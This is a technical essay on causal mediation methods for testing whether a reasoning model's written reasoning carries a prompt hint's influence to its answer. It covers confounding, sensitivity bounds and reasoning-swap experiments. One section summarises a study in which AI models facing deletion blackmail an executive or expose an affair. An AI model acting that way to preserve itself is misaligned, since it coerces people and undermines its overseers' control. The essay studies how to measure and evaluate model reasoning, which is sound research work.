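The average of the odds is at least as large as the exact odds, and exceeds them by no more than the factor for the most affected group. An approximate effect is a ratio of two such averages, so it can differ from the exact effect by at most that factor in either direction. If the outcome's probability is at most 10% in every group, the error is at most about 11%. If the probability is at most 2%, the error is at most about 2%. The actual error can be much smaller. When the four probabilities ranged from 3% to 10% in Samoilenko and Lefebvre's simulations, the approximate total effect was off by less than 1%.

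An error of 11% may still matter because it would be nearly as large as the sampling error in the professor example, where the 95% interval for the total indirect effect extends about 13% either side of the estimate. If an evaluator has to use the approximation, an outcome rate of 2% in every group is the safer limit.

### What to do in practice

The check takes a few minutes:

1. **Tabulate the outcome in all four groups.** The table of counts by X, M and Y gives the share with Y = 1 in each. If the regressions include covariates, check the shares within types of task too, because a group with 4% misconduct overall may include one type of task with 40%.
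2. **Look at the number of runs behind each share.** It takes 29 runs without a single case to rule out a rate above 10%, and 149 to rule out one above 2%.
3. **Use the exact formulas unless all four shares are small.** Even when they are, the approximation saves very little work.
4. **Compare published effects with the raw total.** When reading someone else's analysis, multiply the direct and indirect effects and compare the product with the overall odds ratio.

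If the product of the two approximate effects is far from the total effect, the rare-outcome assumption may not hold. Samoilenko and Lefebvre studied 6,197 pregnancies in women with asthma to estimate how much of the effect of placental abruption (early separation of the placenta) on low birthweight ran through premature birth. The approximate effects were 2.24 and 3.03, which multiply to 6.79, but the conventional estimate of the total effect was 5.13. A close match is weaker evidence that the assumption holds, because the controls-only version matches the total effect even when it divides that effect wrongly.

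The exact formulas solve only this problem. Doretti and colleagues make clear that they require the same conditions about hidden common causes as the approximate formulas, and they cannot correct mislabelled transcripts. They can also give wrong estimates when misconduct is overrepresented in the sample. In Caubet and colleagues' simulation, the exact method without weighting gave a direct effect of 2.73 and an indirect effect of 1.93, when the true values were 3.53 and 1.46. The exact formulas can also be inaccurate when there are too few cases. In Cheng and colleagues' simulations, the exact estimate of the indirect effect was noticeably too small even with 20,000 observations when the outcome had a frequency of 1% and the total odds ratio was only 1.2, because each sample contained only about 200 cases.

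## Checking for hidden causes shared by the reasoning and the answer

An analyst can apply the exact formulas correctly and still find a large indirect effect when the reasoning has no influence on the answer. This happens when something unmeasured makes a run both argue for B and answer B. Epidemiologists can usually only guess at such hidden causes, but we know how a language model produces text, so we can say fairly precisely where one could enter and where it could not.

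### The four conditions

The mediation formula has a causal meaning only under the four conditions mentioned earlier. Ding and VanderWeele (2016) write these conditions as statements of independence in *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding*. In the table, ⊥ means "is independent of". Y(x,m) is the answer a run would give if someone set the prompt to x and the label to m, and M(x) is the label its reasoning would get under prompt x. Each statement must hold among runs with the same values of the measured covariates.

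| Condition | Statement | Does randomising the hint secure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unmeasured influences both the prompt and the answer | Y(x,m) ⊥ X | yes |
| Nothing unmeasured influences both the reasoning and the answer | Y(x,m) ⊥ M, given X | no |
| Nothing unmeasured influences both the prompt and the reasoning | M(x) ⊥ X | yes |
| Cross-world independence | Y(x,m) ⊥ M(x*) | no |

An unmeasured influence on both the mediator and the outcome can make results misleading, as in the trial of cognitive behavioural therapy. VanderWeele reports that a regression of depressive symptoms on therapy and antidepressant use gives antidepressants a positive coefficient, as if the drugs made depression worse. The estimated direct effect of therapy is then larger than its total effect. The people taking the drugs were almost certainly those in harder circumstances, such as a bereavement. Similarly,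 if a model rechecks its work mainly on hard questions, rechecking could falsely appear to lower accuracy.

Cross-world independence is an assumption about how the answer under one prompt relates to the reasoning under the other. Ding and VanderWeele point out that even randomising both the exposure (the hint) and the mediator (the reasoning) would not guarantee it. Doretti and colleagues explain that, in practice, the assumption amounts to the earlier requirement that the hint must not affect anything that influences both the reasoning and the answer. VanderWeele adds that this requirement becomes less plausible as more time passes between the exposure and the mediator. A hint comes before the first word of the reasoning, and the argument for B may come several pages later, so the hint can change many sentences in between.

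Ding and VanderWeele define the effects without this condition. They replace the reasoning that the same run would have produced under the other prompt with a random draw from the reasoning that the other prompt produces at the same covariate values. The formulas stay the same. Evaluators lose little by using this definition, since they mostly care about rates over many runs, but unmeasured common causes remain a problem.

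### Where a hidden cause can enter

In an evaluation of a single model, the weights are the same in every run, so the model's built-in tendencies can't be a hidden cause shared by the reasoning and the answer. The weights may make the model prone to choose B, but because a constant can't produce a correlation, they cannot explain why some runs argue for B and answer B while others do neither. They become a hidden cause only if the evaluator pools runs from several models, or if a provider updates a hosted model halfway through the study. By contrast, *FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that grade the steps of their own reasoning, treats the model's internal bias as an unobserved confounder of every variable in its diagram.

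The question, the prompt and the sampling do vary. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes a causal model of text generation. At each step, the network turns the prompt and the text so far into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A sampler then picks one, using random noise that is independent of the noise at every other step. The network's internal states at earlier positions also feed into later ones, but they add no information because the prompt and the text so far fully determine them. The network has no other memory.

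Suppose we consider a single question, with the complete reasoning as the mediator. The noise that shaped the reasoning is independent of the noise that picks the answer. Once we know the prompt and the reasoning text, no other factor could have influenced both the reasoning and the answer, so the conditions hold within that question.

It is harder to know how one particular run would have gone under the other prompt. Chatzi and colleagues note that sampling mechanisms with identical probabilities can give different counterfactual texts, so they have to choose a mechanism. According to *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025), the mechanism they chose always makes the token the model actually wrote more likely in the counterfactual run. Natural effects don't require this choice because they are averages over runs and depend only on the probabilities.

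But evaluators cannot fit a regression to whole texts, because hardly any text occurs twice. Two steps that make the analysis feasible also reintroduce hidden causes.

**Pooling questions.** Before it writes anything, a model may lean towards B on some questions and not others, and a hint can create a lean where there was none. The success of Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes suggests that such leans exist. The lean is constant for a given question and prompt, but it varies across questions and can influence both the reasoning and the answer.

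Reducing the reasoning text to a label, M, can hide a common cause of M and the answer, even within a single question. Suppose the reasoning about a history question begins with a misremembered date, which makes the model both argue for B and answer B. M records only the argument, so the wrong date stays hidden. If the hint makes this error more likely, cross-world independence also fails.

For some systems, even the whole visible text leaves hidden causes:

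- **Hidden or summarised reasoning.** If the provider shows only a summary, the unseen original influences both the summary that the judge labels and the answer.
- **Tools with outside state.** An agent's behaviour may depend on a server, a database or another agent. If a server is slow in some runs, the agent may write about taking a shortcut and also fail the task for lack of time, and the transcript may never mention the server.
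- **Reasoning in activations.** Some designs pass internal vectors from one step of reasoning to the next instead of sampled words. The text then no longer contains everything that the later steps receive.

### An example in which the reasoning has no effect

Suppose a model leans towards B on 10% of questions without the hint and on 40% with it. When it has the lean, its reasoning argues for B with probability 0.9, and its answer is B with probability 0.9, independently of the reasoning. When it doesn't, each probability is 0.05. The text has no effect on the answer at all. An evaluator who can't see the lean would record these shares:

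| Prompt | Reasoning | Share of that prompt's runs | Share answering B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | argues for B | 13.5% | 61.7% |
| No hint | does not | 86.5% | 6.0% |
| Hint | argues for B | 39.0% | 83.5% |
| Hint | does not | 61.0% | 10.6% |

The reasoning seems to matter enormously. An argument for B appears to multiply the odds of B by 25 without the hint and by 43 with it. For the hinted prompt with unhinted reasoning, the mediation formula gives 0.835 × 0.135 + 0.106 × 0.865 = 0.204, which leads to these odds ratios:

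| Effect | From the regressions | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Pure direct | 1.64 | 4.10 |
| Total indirect | 2.49 | 1 |
| Total effect | 4.10 | 4.10 |

The error arises because the regression can't separate the effect of arguing for B from the effect of the lean. Among hinted runs, 92% of those that argue for B have the lean, compared with 7% of the rest.

An evaluator who believed these estimates might install a filter that replaced hinted reasoning with unhinted reasoning, expecting the rate of B answers to fall from 39% to 20%, but the rate would stay at 39%.

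Adjusting for how often the model answers B without the hint hardly helps. Suppose the evaluator measures this rate for each question in separate runs and adds it to both regressions. If the model keeps its existing leans when the hint is present, the estimates become 1.66 and 2.47. The covariate identifies the questions on which the model already leaned without the hint, but most of the confounding comes from leans that the hint creates.

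If the evaluator measures the lean in every run, perhaps with a probe, and adds it as an ordinary covariate, the estimate is wrong in a different way. Among runs with the same lean, the hint changes nothing, so the estimated direct effect is an odds ratio of 1. The hint acts through the lean, so holding the lean fixed removes the effect the evaluator wants to measure. A common cause that the prompt affects is therefore a problem even when the evaluator can measure it.

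The same table could come from a single question if the shared cause were the misremembered date instead of the lean, and the date appeared in 10% of runs without the hint and 40% with it. The argument for B would still have no effect, so the indirect effect through M would still be 1. But all of the hint's influence would now pass through the text, so a filter that rewrote the whole reasoning would work, while one that removed only the argument for B would not. The table would also be the same if the argument did cause the answer.

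### A published regression on résumés

Macar and colleagues published the analysis closest to the method described here. They asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job, keeping each résumé the same but changing the name to suggest a Black or White woman or man. They selected eight prompts on which the model's decisions varied, with 46% favouring an interview on average, and generated 500 runs for each résumé and type of name. They then replaced names and pronouns in the reasoning with neutral words and sorted its sentences into 32 clusters by meaning.

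For each résumé, a regression predicted the yes-or-no decision from whether the candidate was a Black woman or a White man and from 16 mediators, each recording whether a certain type of sentence appeared. The mediation was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. On average, 77.5% of the name's effect ran through the sentences.

This analysis meets those of the four conditions that rule out anything else influencing both the name and the reasoning or decision, because the researchers chose the names. They also fitted a separate regression for each résumé. Within one résumé, the model's initial lean can differ only between names, and the regression's term for the name accounts for that difference, so the error in the lean example can't arise here.

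The weak point is that the text is reduced to 16 labels. The labels leave out how strongly the model makes a point, the order of its points, and the content of sentences outside those clusters. If the name changes any of these, and they influence both the labelled sentences and the decision, the 77.5% is biased. We can't tell from the regression by how much.

A sentence that announces the decision would be an extreme case. Macar and colleagues note that "Therefore, the answer is no" coincides with a refusal 99% of the time, although its causal effect is tiny because the earlier text has already determined the answer. If any of the 16 mediators recorded such sentences, those mediators could inflate the 77.5%.

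Their resampling experiment gives better evidence that the reasoning matters. They restarted the model from each sentence and measured how the rate of "yes" changed when that sentence was included. They kept all the earlier text unchanged, so no earlier sentence could be a hidden cause. They found, for example, that sentences describing the candidate as overqualified pushed the decision strongly towards "no".

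The difference in how often a type of sentence appeared for the two candidates was correlated with that type's causal effect (r = 0.25, p = 0.004), in the direction of the hiring bias that earlier work had found. So some of the name's effect probably runs through the reasoning, but we can't tell from a correlation of this size whether the share is nearer 77.5% or 40%.

### Running each question many times

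An evaluator can remove the confounding that comes from pooling by running each question many times under each prompt. The steps are:

1. For each question, estimate how often the reasoning argues for B under each prompt.
2. For the same question, estimate how often the answer is B for each combination of prompt and label.
3. Apply the mediation formula to that question alone.
4. Average each of the four probabilities over the questions, then form the odds ratios.

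In the lean example, suppose again that the model keeps any lean towards B when the hint is added. It then leans towards B under both prompts on 10% of questions, only with the hint on 30%, and under neither prompt on 60%. With the hint, it answers B at rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05 on these groups, whatever the reasoning contains. The rate of B answers in the mixed case is 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.9 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.39, which gives the correct indirect effect of 1 and direct effect of 4.10.

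This estimate requires many runs. On the questions where the hint creates the lean, 95% of the unhinted reasoning does not argue for B. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on hinted runs whose reasoning doesn't argue for B either, and these are only a tenth of the hinted runs on those questions. With 20 hinted runs per question, there would be two such runs on average, and one question in eight would have none. Five to ten runs per prompt are enough for a pooled regression but far too few here, and 50 would be more realistic.

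With fewer runs, an analyst can add a rough measure of the lean to the outcome model, namely the share of the question's runs under the same prompt whose reasoning argues for B. When the formula combines the hinted prompt with unhinted reasoning, this share has to stay at its hinted value, because the hinted prompt produces the lean. A share based on only ten runs is noisy, so adjusting for it removes only part of the bias.

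With even a few repeated runs, the evaluator can usefully compare runs that have the same question and prompt but different labels. If an argument for B multiplies the odds of B by 43 in the pooled data but barely changes them within questions, the pooled estimate mostly reflects differences between questions. In the résumé study, each regression already made this comparison within one résumé.

Repeated runs don't solve the problem of the misremembered date, but the evaluator can address it by keeping the reasoning up to a chosen point, generating many continuations from there, and coding M from only the next few sentences of each. All the continuations share the earlier text, so that text can't be a hidden cause. The result applies only to that starting point, though, and covering a whole transcript requires many starting points. Pasting the complete reasoning produced under one prompt after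 the other prompt avoids the need to code M.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Sometimes an evaluator has only old transcripts, with one run per question. In a *sensitivity analysis*, the analyst then works out how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion. Ding and VanderWeele measure its strength with two ratios:

- **Effect on the outcome.** Among hinted runs with the same label, this is the largest factor by which the hidden cause changes the probability of B.
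- **Imbalance between the prompts.** Among runs with the same label, this is the largest factor by which any state of the hidden cause is more common under one prompt than under the other.

An imbalance can arise even though the evaluator assigned the hint at random. Without the hint, the reasoning supports B mainly on questions where B is tempting, but adding the hint makes it support B on many other questions too. Among runs whose reasoning supports B, tempting questions therefore make up a larger share without the hint than with it.

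The two ratios, r and s, combine into a *bounding factor*, rs/(r + s − 1). Dividing the mixed-case probability by this factor gives the lowest value that probability could have. Ding and VanderWeele derived this lower limit. Sjölander and Waernbaum (2024) added an upper limit in *Improved sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator–outcome confounding*, measuring the imbalance in the opposite direction.

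In the professor example, the mixed case was 0.27. If every ratio is at most 2, the bounding factor is 4/3, and the true value lies between 0.27 ÷ (4/3) = 0.20 and 0.27 × (4/3) = 0.36. The odds ratio for the pure direct effect then lies between 1.78 and 3.94, and the odds ratio for the total indirect effect lies between 1.64 and 3.64. Both would stay above 1 with a hidden cause of this strength, but we could no longer tell which effect was larger.

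The *mediational E-value* of an effect is how large the two ratios must be, if they are equal, for a hidden cause to account for the whole effect. For an effect R, expressed as a ratio of probabilities greater than 1, the E-value is R + √(R(R − 1)). In the professor example, the indirect effect is 0.48/0.27 = 1.78, so its E-value is 1.78 + √(1.78 × 0.78) = 2.95. The direct effect is 0.27/0.125 = 2.16, so its E-value is 3.74.

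Published studies often describe such E-values as reassuring. *The contribution of work and health-related lifestyle to educational inequalities*, a study of older workers in Germany, reports an E-value of 1.92 for the indirect effect among women. An unmeasured factor associated with both the mediators and physical health by a ratio of 1.92 could account for the whole indirect effect. The study calls its E-values relatively high and concludes that only moderate to strong confounding could explain the effects away.

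Evaluators of language models should be more cautious than epidemiologists, because hidden causes can be much stronger in their data. A model may answer B almost always on one question and almost never on another. In the lean example, the lean multiplies the probability of B by 18, far more than the indirect effect's E-value of 3.23, which would look respectable in epidemiology.

The imbalance between prompts can also be large. It is usually smaller than the exposure's effect on the mediator, so a weak effect usually means a small imbalance. Ding and VanderWeele discuss genetic variants that raise the risk of lung cancer and only slightly affect smoking, the mediator. The direct effect was 1.72 (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 2.21). If the imbalance was at most 1.40, a hidden cause would have to multiply the risk of cancer by 8.93 to bring the lower limit down to 1. The professor's hint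 makes arguments for B four times as common, so the evaluator has no comparable reason to expect a small imbalance.

A more basic limitation is that both the bounding factor and the E-value assume that the exposure does not affect the hidden cause. They cover causes such as a question's difficulty, which the hint does not change, but not causes that the hint makes more likely, such as a lean toward one answer or a wrong date.

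Sjölander and Waernbaum also give limits that don't depend on any assumed strength. These rely only on the randomised prompt and the counts, so they remain valid when the hint affects the hidden cause. In the professor example, 12% of hinted runs answer B without arguing for it. At most 10% of runs would have argued for B under the other prompt, so at least 12 − 10 = 2% answer B in the mixed case. Similarly, 48% of hinted runs neither argue for B nor answer B, so at least 48 − 10 = 38% give another answer in the mixed case, and at most 62% answer B. The direct odds ratio could be anything from 0.14 to 11.4, and the indirect one anything from 0.57 to 45.

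These limits are too wide to be useful here, but in other cases they can prove that a direct effect exists. In Sjölander and Waernbaum's invented example, the outcome has a probability of 0.54 without the exposure and at least 0.59 in the mixed case, so there must be some direct effect, whatever the hidden causes. Ding and VanderWeele's formula had suggested that a hidden cause with both ratios at 2.13 could account for all of the apparent direct effect.

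For hints, the limits are most informative when the coded feature is rare under both prompts. Suppose the professor's hint still raised B answers from 12.5% to 48%, but only 1% of unhinted runs and 5% of hinted runs argued for B. Then at least 43% of hinted runs would answer B without arguing for it, and the mixed case would be at least 42%. Because 42% is above the unhinted rate of 12.5%, there would be a direct effect even if the reasoning and the answer shared hidden causes.

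## Swapping reasoning between prompts to estimate the effects

The regression approach estimates the two mixed cases from ordinary runs, and most of its assumptions are needed to justify that step. An evaluator who can insert text into a model's reasoning can run the mixed cases directly. The evaluator gives the model the hinted prompt with reasoning it wrote without the hint, or the unhinted prompt with reasoning it wrote with the hint, and counts the answers.

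### The procedure

1. For each question, sample reasoning under the unhinted prompt and under the hinted prompt, and save the texts.
2. Pair every text with both prompts. Put the text where the model's own reasoning would go, followed by the marker that closes the reasoning.
3. Have the model answer, and record either whether the answer is B or the probability the model gives to B.
4. Average the results for each of the four combinations, first over the texts for a question and then over the questions.
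5. Convert the four averages to odds and divide.

Suppose an evaluator does this in the professor example and gets the following (invented) shares of B answers, with the odds in brackets.

| | Unhinted reasoning | Hinted reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt without the hint** | 0.125 (0.143) | 0.40 (0.667) |
| **Prompt with the hint** | 0.20 (0.25) | 0.48 (0.923) |

The odds ratios need no regression and no label for the reasoning.

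| Effect | From the regressions | From the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Pure direct | 2.59 | 1.75 |
| Total indirect | 2.50 | 3.69 |
| Total direct | 1.71 | 1.38 |
| Pure indirect | 3.77 | 4.67 |

The two methods' estimates differ partly because the swap treats the whole text as the mediator. Suppose the hint makes the arguments for B stronger as well as more common. The regression counts the extra strength as a direct effect, while the swap counts it as indirect. This would produce a gap like the one above. A hidden cause usually produces the opposite gap. In the earlier example, where the model's lean towards B drove both its reasoning and its answer, the mediation formula gave 20% for the mixed case. A swap would give the correct 39%, because the pasted text stays the same whatever the model's lean.

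The two ordinary cells are worth producing by pasting too, with each text after its own prompt. If hinted runs end in B 48% of the time but their pasted copies do so only 42%, something about the pasting has changed the model's behaviour. A missing line break can cause this. The evaluator should fix the problem before trusting the mixed cells.

Zaman and Srivastava record the probability the model gives to the hinted answer, which carries more information than a single sampled answer. As before, the evaluator has to average the probabilities before converting them to odds. For two texts with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.99, averaging the probabilities first gives odds of 2.9, whereas averaging the odds would give 50.

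They report the two pure effects, so they use only three of the four cells. The fourth cell, the hinted prompt with its own reasoning, takes almost no extra work because the texts already exist. Including it gives the total effect and both ways of splitting it.

### A combination that no patient can receive

A doctor can't do the same with a patient, because the patient would have to go through the experiment both untreated and treated. In *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020) allow one rare exception, a valid crossover trial, in which the first experiment has no lasting effect on the patient.

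A language model carries nothing over from one run to the next unless someone puts it in the prompt. Its reasoning, which is the mediator, is text, so the evaluator can copy it exactly.

Robins and colleagues use two invented studies of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness, to show that randomising both the treatment and the mediator isn't an adequate substitute. In the first study, a trial, researchers assign the drug at random, and a clinic treats a side effect that can damage the eyes. In the second, people choose whether to take the drug, and there is no clinic. People who readily accept medical care are more likely to take the drug in the second study, and they would also be more likely to accept the clinic's treatment in the trial. In the mixed case, a patient has access to the clinic but takes the drug only if they would have chosen it without a clinic.

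The mediation formula gives the wrong answer in this case. But a trial that randomised both access to the clinic and the drug would show no sign of a hidden cause, because willingness to accept care affects eyesight only inside the trial, where it no longer affects who gets the drug.

If an evaluator could rule out every hidden cause except this undetectable kind, the formula's 27% for the professor example would become a range of 10% to 30%, using limits from Robins and colleagues. The pure direct odds ratio could then be anything from 0.78 to 3.00. An evaluator can instead measure the mixed case directly by swapping the reasoning between prompts.

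### Interventional and separable effects

Statisticians have proposed two replacements for natural effects that avoid the unobservable combination. A reasoning swap is close to both.

*Interventional effects* replace the run's own reasoning with a random draw, as Ding and VanderWeele do. In a swap, the evaluator does much the same by drawing a text at random from the reasoning the other prompt produced. For a single question with the complete text as the mediator, the interventional and natural effects are equal, because the noise that shaped the text is independent of the noise that determines the answer.

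Natural and interventional indirect effects can differ if the reasoning is drawn across questions. Chen and Lin (2025), in *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect*, apply the criterion that any indirect effect should be zero if, for every individual, either the exposure doesn't change the mediator or the mediator doesn't change the outcome. Natural effects always meet this criterion, but interventional effects can fail it.

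For example, suppose that on half the questions, the hint raises the share of reasoning that argues for B from 0% to 100%, but the model answers B 50% of the time whatever the reasoning says. On the other half, the reasoning argues for B 50% of the time with or without the hint, and the answer always follows it. The hint has no indirect effect on any question, but it raises the share of reasoning that argues for B across all the questions from 25% to 75%. If an evaluator drew each question's label, for B or not, from these pooled shares, the rate of B answers would rise from 37.5% to 62.5%, an indirect odds ratio of 2.8. The reasoning texts used for a question should therefore always come from that question.

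The *separable effects* approach splits the exposure into parts instead. Robins and Richardson introduced the idea around 2010, and Robins and colleagues illustrate it with nicotine-free cigarettes. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other toxins in smoke don't affect blood pressure. Someone who smokes nicotine-free cigarettes would then have a smoker's exposure to the other toxins and a non-smoker's blood pressure. A future trial could test this mixed case without setting anyone's blood pressure.

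A suitable split is often hard to find. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) gives the example of knee surgery, with walking speed as the mediator. The quality of the artificial knee and the skill of the surgeon are clearly separate components, but both probably affect walking speed, so neither can be the part that affects the outcome without changing walking speed.

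A hint in a prompt can be split by time into two components, the hint as the model sees it while reasoning and the hint as the model sees it while answering. The second can't affect the reasoning, which has already finished. The first must affect the answer only through the reasoning text, and whether it does depends on how the evaluator removes the hint. Models usually store their internal states for earlier text to avoid recomputing them. If the evaluator deletes the hint but keeps the stored states for the reasoning, those states still carry information about the hint, so the model has to process the new prompt and the pasted reasoning from the beginning.

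### Forcing an answer or letting the reasoning continue

When the pasted reasoning is complete, the evaluator should close it and force the model to answer immediately. If the model can continue reasoning, it may notice the professor's hint in the new prompt, argue for B and answer B. The analysis would then count the hint's influence as a direct effect, although it passed through the reasoning the model added.

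Forcing a model to answer partway through its reasoning can be misleading. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, compared this with letting the model continue, using 20 attempts at ten hard mathematics problems by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They first stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately, repeating this 100 times. Sentences that carried out calculations seemed to matter most. When the model instead continued reasoning from each point, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt mattered more. A plan may determine the eventual answer, but it can't change a forced answer much until the model has done the calculation.

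Macar and colleagues let the model continue the reasoning. For each of 40 questions, they took one hinted reasoning text, cut it off after each sentence in turn, placed each opening part after the unhinted prompt, and sampled 100 continuations. Pasting no sentences gives an ordinary unhinted run, and pasting all of them comes close to the mixed case of unhinted prompt and hinted reasoning. The points in between show how the pure indirect effect builds up over the text.

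Such detail takes a lot of computation. The texts in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences, so generating 100 continuations from each sentence would require about 14,400 continuations per text, whereas swapping the complete text takes only one short answer per prompt.

### Keeping or removing the stated answer

Complete reasoning usually ends by stating the answer, and Garcia found in experiments that smaller models mostly copy that line. If reasoning from the hinted prompt ends with "So the answer is B", pasting it may produce B under any prompt, in which case nearly the whole effect will look indirect.

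This is fine for measuring how much of the hint's influence passes through the text, because that line is part of the text, but it leaves open whether the arguments mattered. To check, the evaluator can repeat the swap with each text cut just before the final answer first appears. If the indirect odds ratio falls from 4.67 to 1.2, most of the effect depended on the model reaching and stating a conclusion. Cutting is better than deleting sentences from the middle, because it leaves an unbroken passage that the model wrote.

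### How many texts

One reasoning text per prompt for each question is enough for a valid average if there are many questions. The within-question regression described earlier needed about 50 runs per prompt because it had to compare rare kinds of reasoning on the same question. The swap needs fewer runs because it creates the combinations of prompt and reasoning that it compares. Each text also appears under both prompts, so differences between texts largely cancel when the evaluator estimates a direct effect.

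A few texts per question are still useful because they show how much the result depends on which text the model happened to write. With 200 questions and five texts per question from each prompt, the evaluator generates 2,000 texts and 4,000 short answers. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole questions, as before.

The texts should be sampled at the temperature at which people normally use the model. Zaman and Srivastava generated most of their reasoning by greedy decoding (a temperature of zero), which gives one text per prompt, and that text may not be typical. If 40% of sampled hinted texts on a question support B, the greedy text might well not support B, and the hint would then seem to have no effect on the reasoning for that question.

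### Access to the model

To run a swap, the evaluator needs to see the full reasoning and replace it with other text. It also helps to read the probabilities of the possible answers. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, report that the interfaces of proprietary frontier models don't let users insert reasoning, so they studied four open models. So only the developer or someone with special access can run a swap on those proprietary models. Other evaluators may have to rely on regressions.

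Researchers could instead paste the reasoning into the user's message. The model may then treat it as someone else's argument and give it more or less weight than its own, so the result would not measure how the model's own reasoning affects its answer.

### Reasoning that mentions a missing hint

Reasoning generated from a hinted prompt may include "the professor thinks it's B", which makes little sense after a prompt that mentions no professor. The model may ignore the remark, discount the whole text, or treat the remark as evidence for B. In the last case, the hint affects the answer indirectly because the reasoning repeats it, but we can learn little from this effect about whether the hint biased the arguments.

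There are several ways to handle reasoning that mentions a missing hint, all with drawbacks. The evaluator can keep only texts that don't mention the hint, as Macar and colleagues did by hand, but the result then applies only to those texts. Deleting the mentions leaves gaps in the argument. It is usually safest to run only the other mixed case, which pairs the hinted prompt with reasoning produced without the hint, because that reasoning can't refer to a missing hint. This gives the pure direct and total indirect effects.

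Even that combination can be unusual, because a model that nearly always discusses a hint would rarely follow the hinted prompt with reasoning that doesn't mention the professor. The evaluator can check by computing each text's probability under both prompts, which takes one pass through the text per prompt. If a text is far less probable under the new prompt than under the original one, the answer after it may not mean much.

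### Text the model would not have written

Macar and colleagues call an edit *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and *off-policy* if not. They compared the two kinds of edit in role-play scenarios in which an AI assistant learns that a company is about to delete it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Models sometimes respond by blackmailing the executive or exposing the affair.

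The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. They wrote some by hand and took others from another model's reasoning or from the same model's reasoning in a different run. For the on-policy version, they had the model write many next sentences at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning. They then compared the text just before and just after each insertion. "Acknowledged" means the model referred to the new sentence but continued as before.

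| Scenario and response | Handwritten | From another model | Same model, other run | Resampled on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail: no effect | 24.5% | 26.1% | 27.6% | 11.4% |
| Blackmail: acknowledged | 10.7% | 9.7% | 10.3% | 21.1% |
| Blackmail: plan changed | 64.7% | 64.2% | 62.0% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing: no effect | 14.0% | 25.7% | 17.8% | 7.1% |
| Whistleblowing: acknowledged | 7.5% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
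| Whistleblowing: plan changed | 78.5% | 70.5% | 77.8% | 87.4% |

The models ignored resampled sentences at most about half as often as off-policy ones. The share of changed plans differed little between the two kinds of sentence in the blackmail scenario, but by about nine percentage points or more in the whistleblowing scenario. Final behaviour differed much more. Off-policy sentences changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little, while resampled sentences cut them by up to 100%.

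Part of the advantage may come from content, since a sentence written for a particular point can address the plan under discussion, unlike a stock phrase such as "But I'm not sure". The pattern also did not hold in mathematics, where the models ignored 32.3% of resampled sentences but only 9.2% of handwritten ones, and handwritten ones changed the plan more often (64.7% against 55.1%). So off-policy text can distort an estimate, but the direction of the distortion may depend on the task.

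A swapped text falls between the two categories. The model wrote all of it for the same question, so each sentence fits the ones before it, but it wrote the text after a different prompt. If the model disregards the text for that reason, its answer will depend more on the prompt, and the swap will overstate the direct effect and understate the indirect one.

A model might also recognise that someone has changed its reasoning and behave differently. Napa and colleagues altered half of a set of reasoning texts and asked models which ones had been altered. The models did no better than chance without a warning that texts might have been altered, and usually only slightly better than chance with one, including when the entire text came from another model.

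The models were much better at locating a single irrelevant sentence. When told that a sentence had been inserted, they found it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on one benchmark, depending on the model. A reference to a professor who isn't in the prompt could stand out in the same way, although the study didn't test swaps between prompts. Stronger models might also detect more.

### When later steps are held fixed

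The same problem arises for agents when an evaluator changes one step and keeps the later ones fixed. Mahale's *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* measures it on a simulated chain of four steps. The first and third do nothing. The second, a "retrieval", is a coin flip, and the fourth, a "tool call", copies the retrieval 90% of the time. The outcome is the average of the retrieval and the tool call.

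To find the retrieval's direct effect, Mahale flips the coin again and keeps the original tool call. Half the time the coin gives the same result as before, and the chain would have produced the original tool call in 89.9% of these cases. When the result differs, the chain would have produced that call in 9.7% of cases. The direct effect depends entirely on the cases where the result differs, because nothing has changed in the others. Averaging over all cases hides the problem, because the average is close to one half however reliably the tool call copies the retrieval. If the copying is 99% reliable, the 89.9% and 9.7% become 99.0% and 1.0%. The more closely a later step follows an earlier one, the less plausible it is to change one and keep the other.

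These figures come from coin flips, and nobody has yet measured the equivalent for a language model in this way, but the reasoning behind them still applies to swaps. A hint changes nothing on many questions, so the swapped text fits well there, which can raise the average plausibility. The evaluator should therefore report separately how probable the texts are under the new prompt for the questions where the hint changed the answer. If the texts are very improbable there, Mahale's advice to treat the simulated chain's indirect effect as a bound instead of a precise estimate seems right for swaps too.

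### Fresh and shared randomness

When later steps run again, they can use new random numbers or the ones from the original run. Mahale shows how much this choice matters for explaining a single run. In the example, the retrieval and the tool call were both 1 in the original run, so the outcome was 1. Redoing the irrelevant first step with new random numbers also redraws the retrieval and the tool call, and the outcome falls to 0.5 on average. Redoing the retrieval also gives 0.5. A step that does nothing therefore appears to have the same effect, −0.5, as the step that decided the outcome.

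With shared randomness, the irrelevant step's effect is exactly zero and the retrieval's effect is still −0.5. But an effect of zero doesn't prove that a step did nothing. In about one run in ten, the tool call does the opposite of the retrieval, and the retrieval's direct and indirect effects cancel.

Each of the four cells in a reasoning swap is an average over many runs, so fresh randomness only adds noise. Shared randomness matters when an evaluator wants to know why one particular transcript ended as it did.

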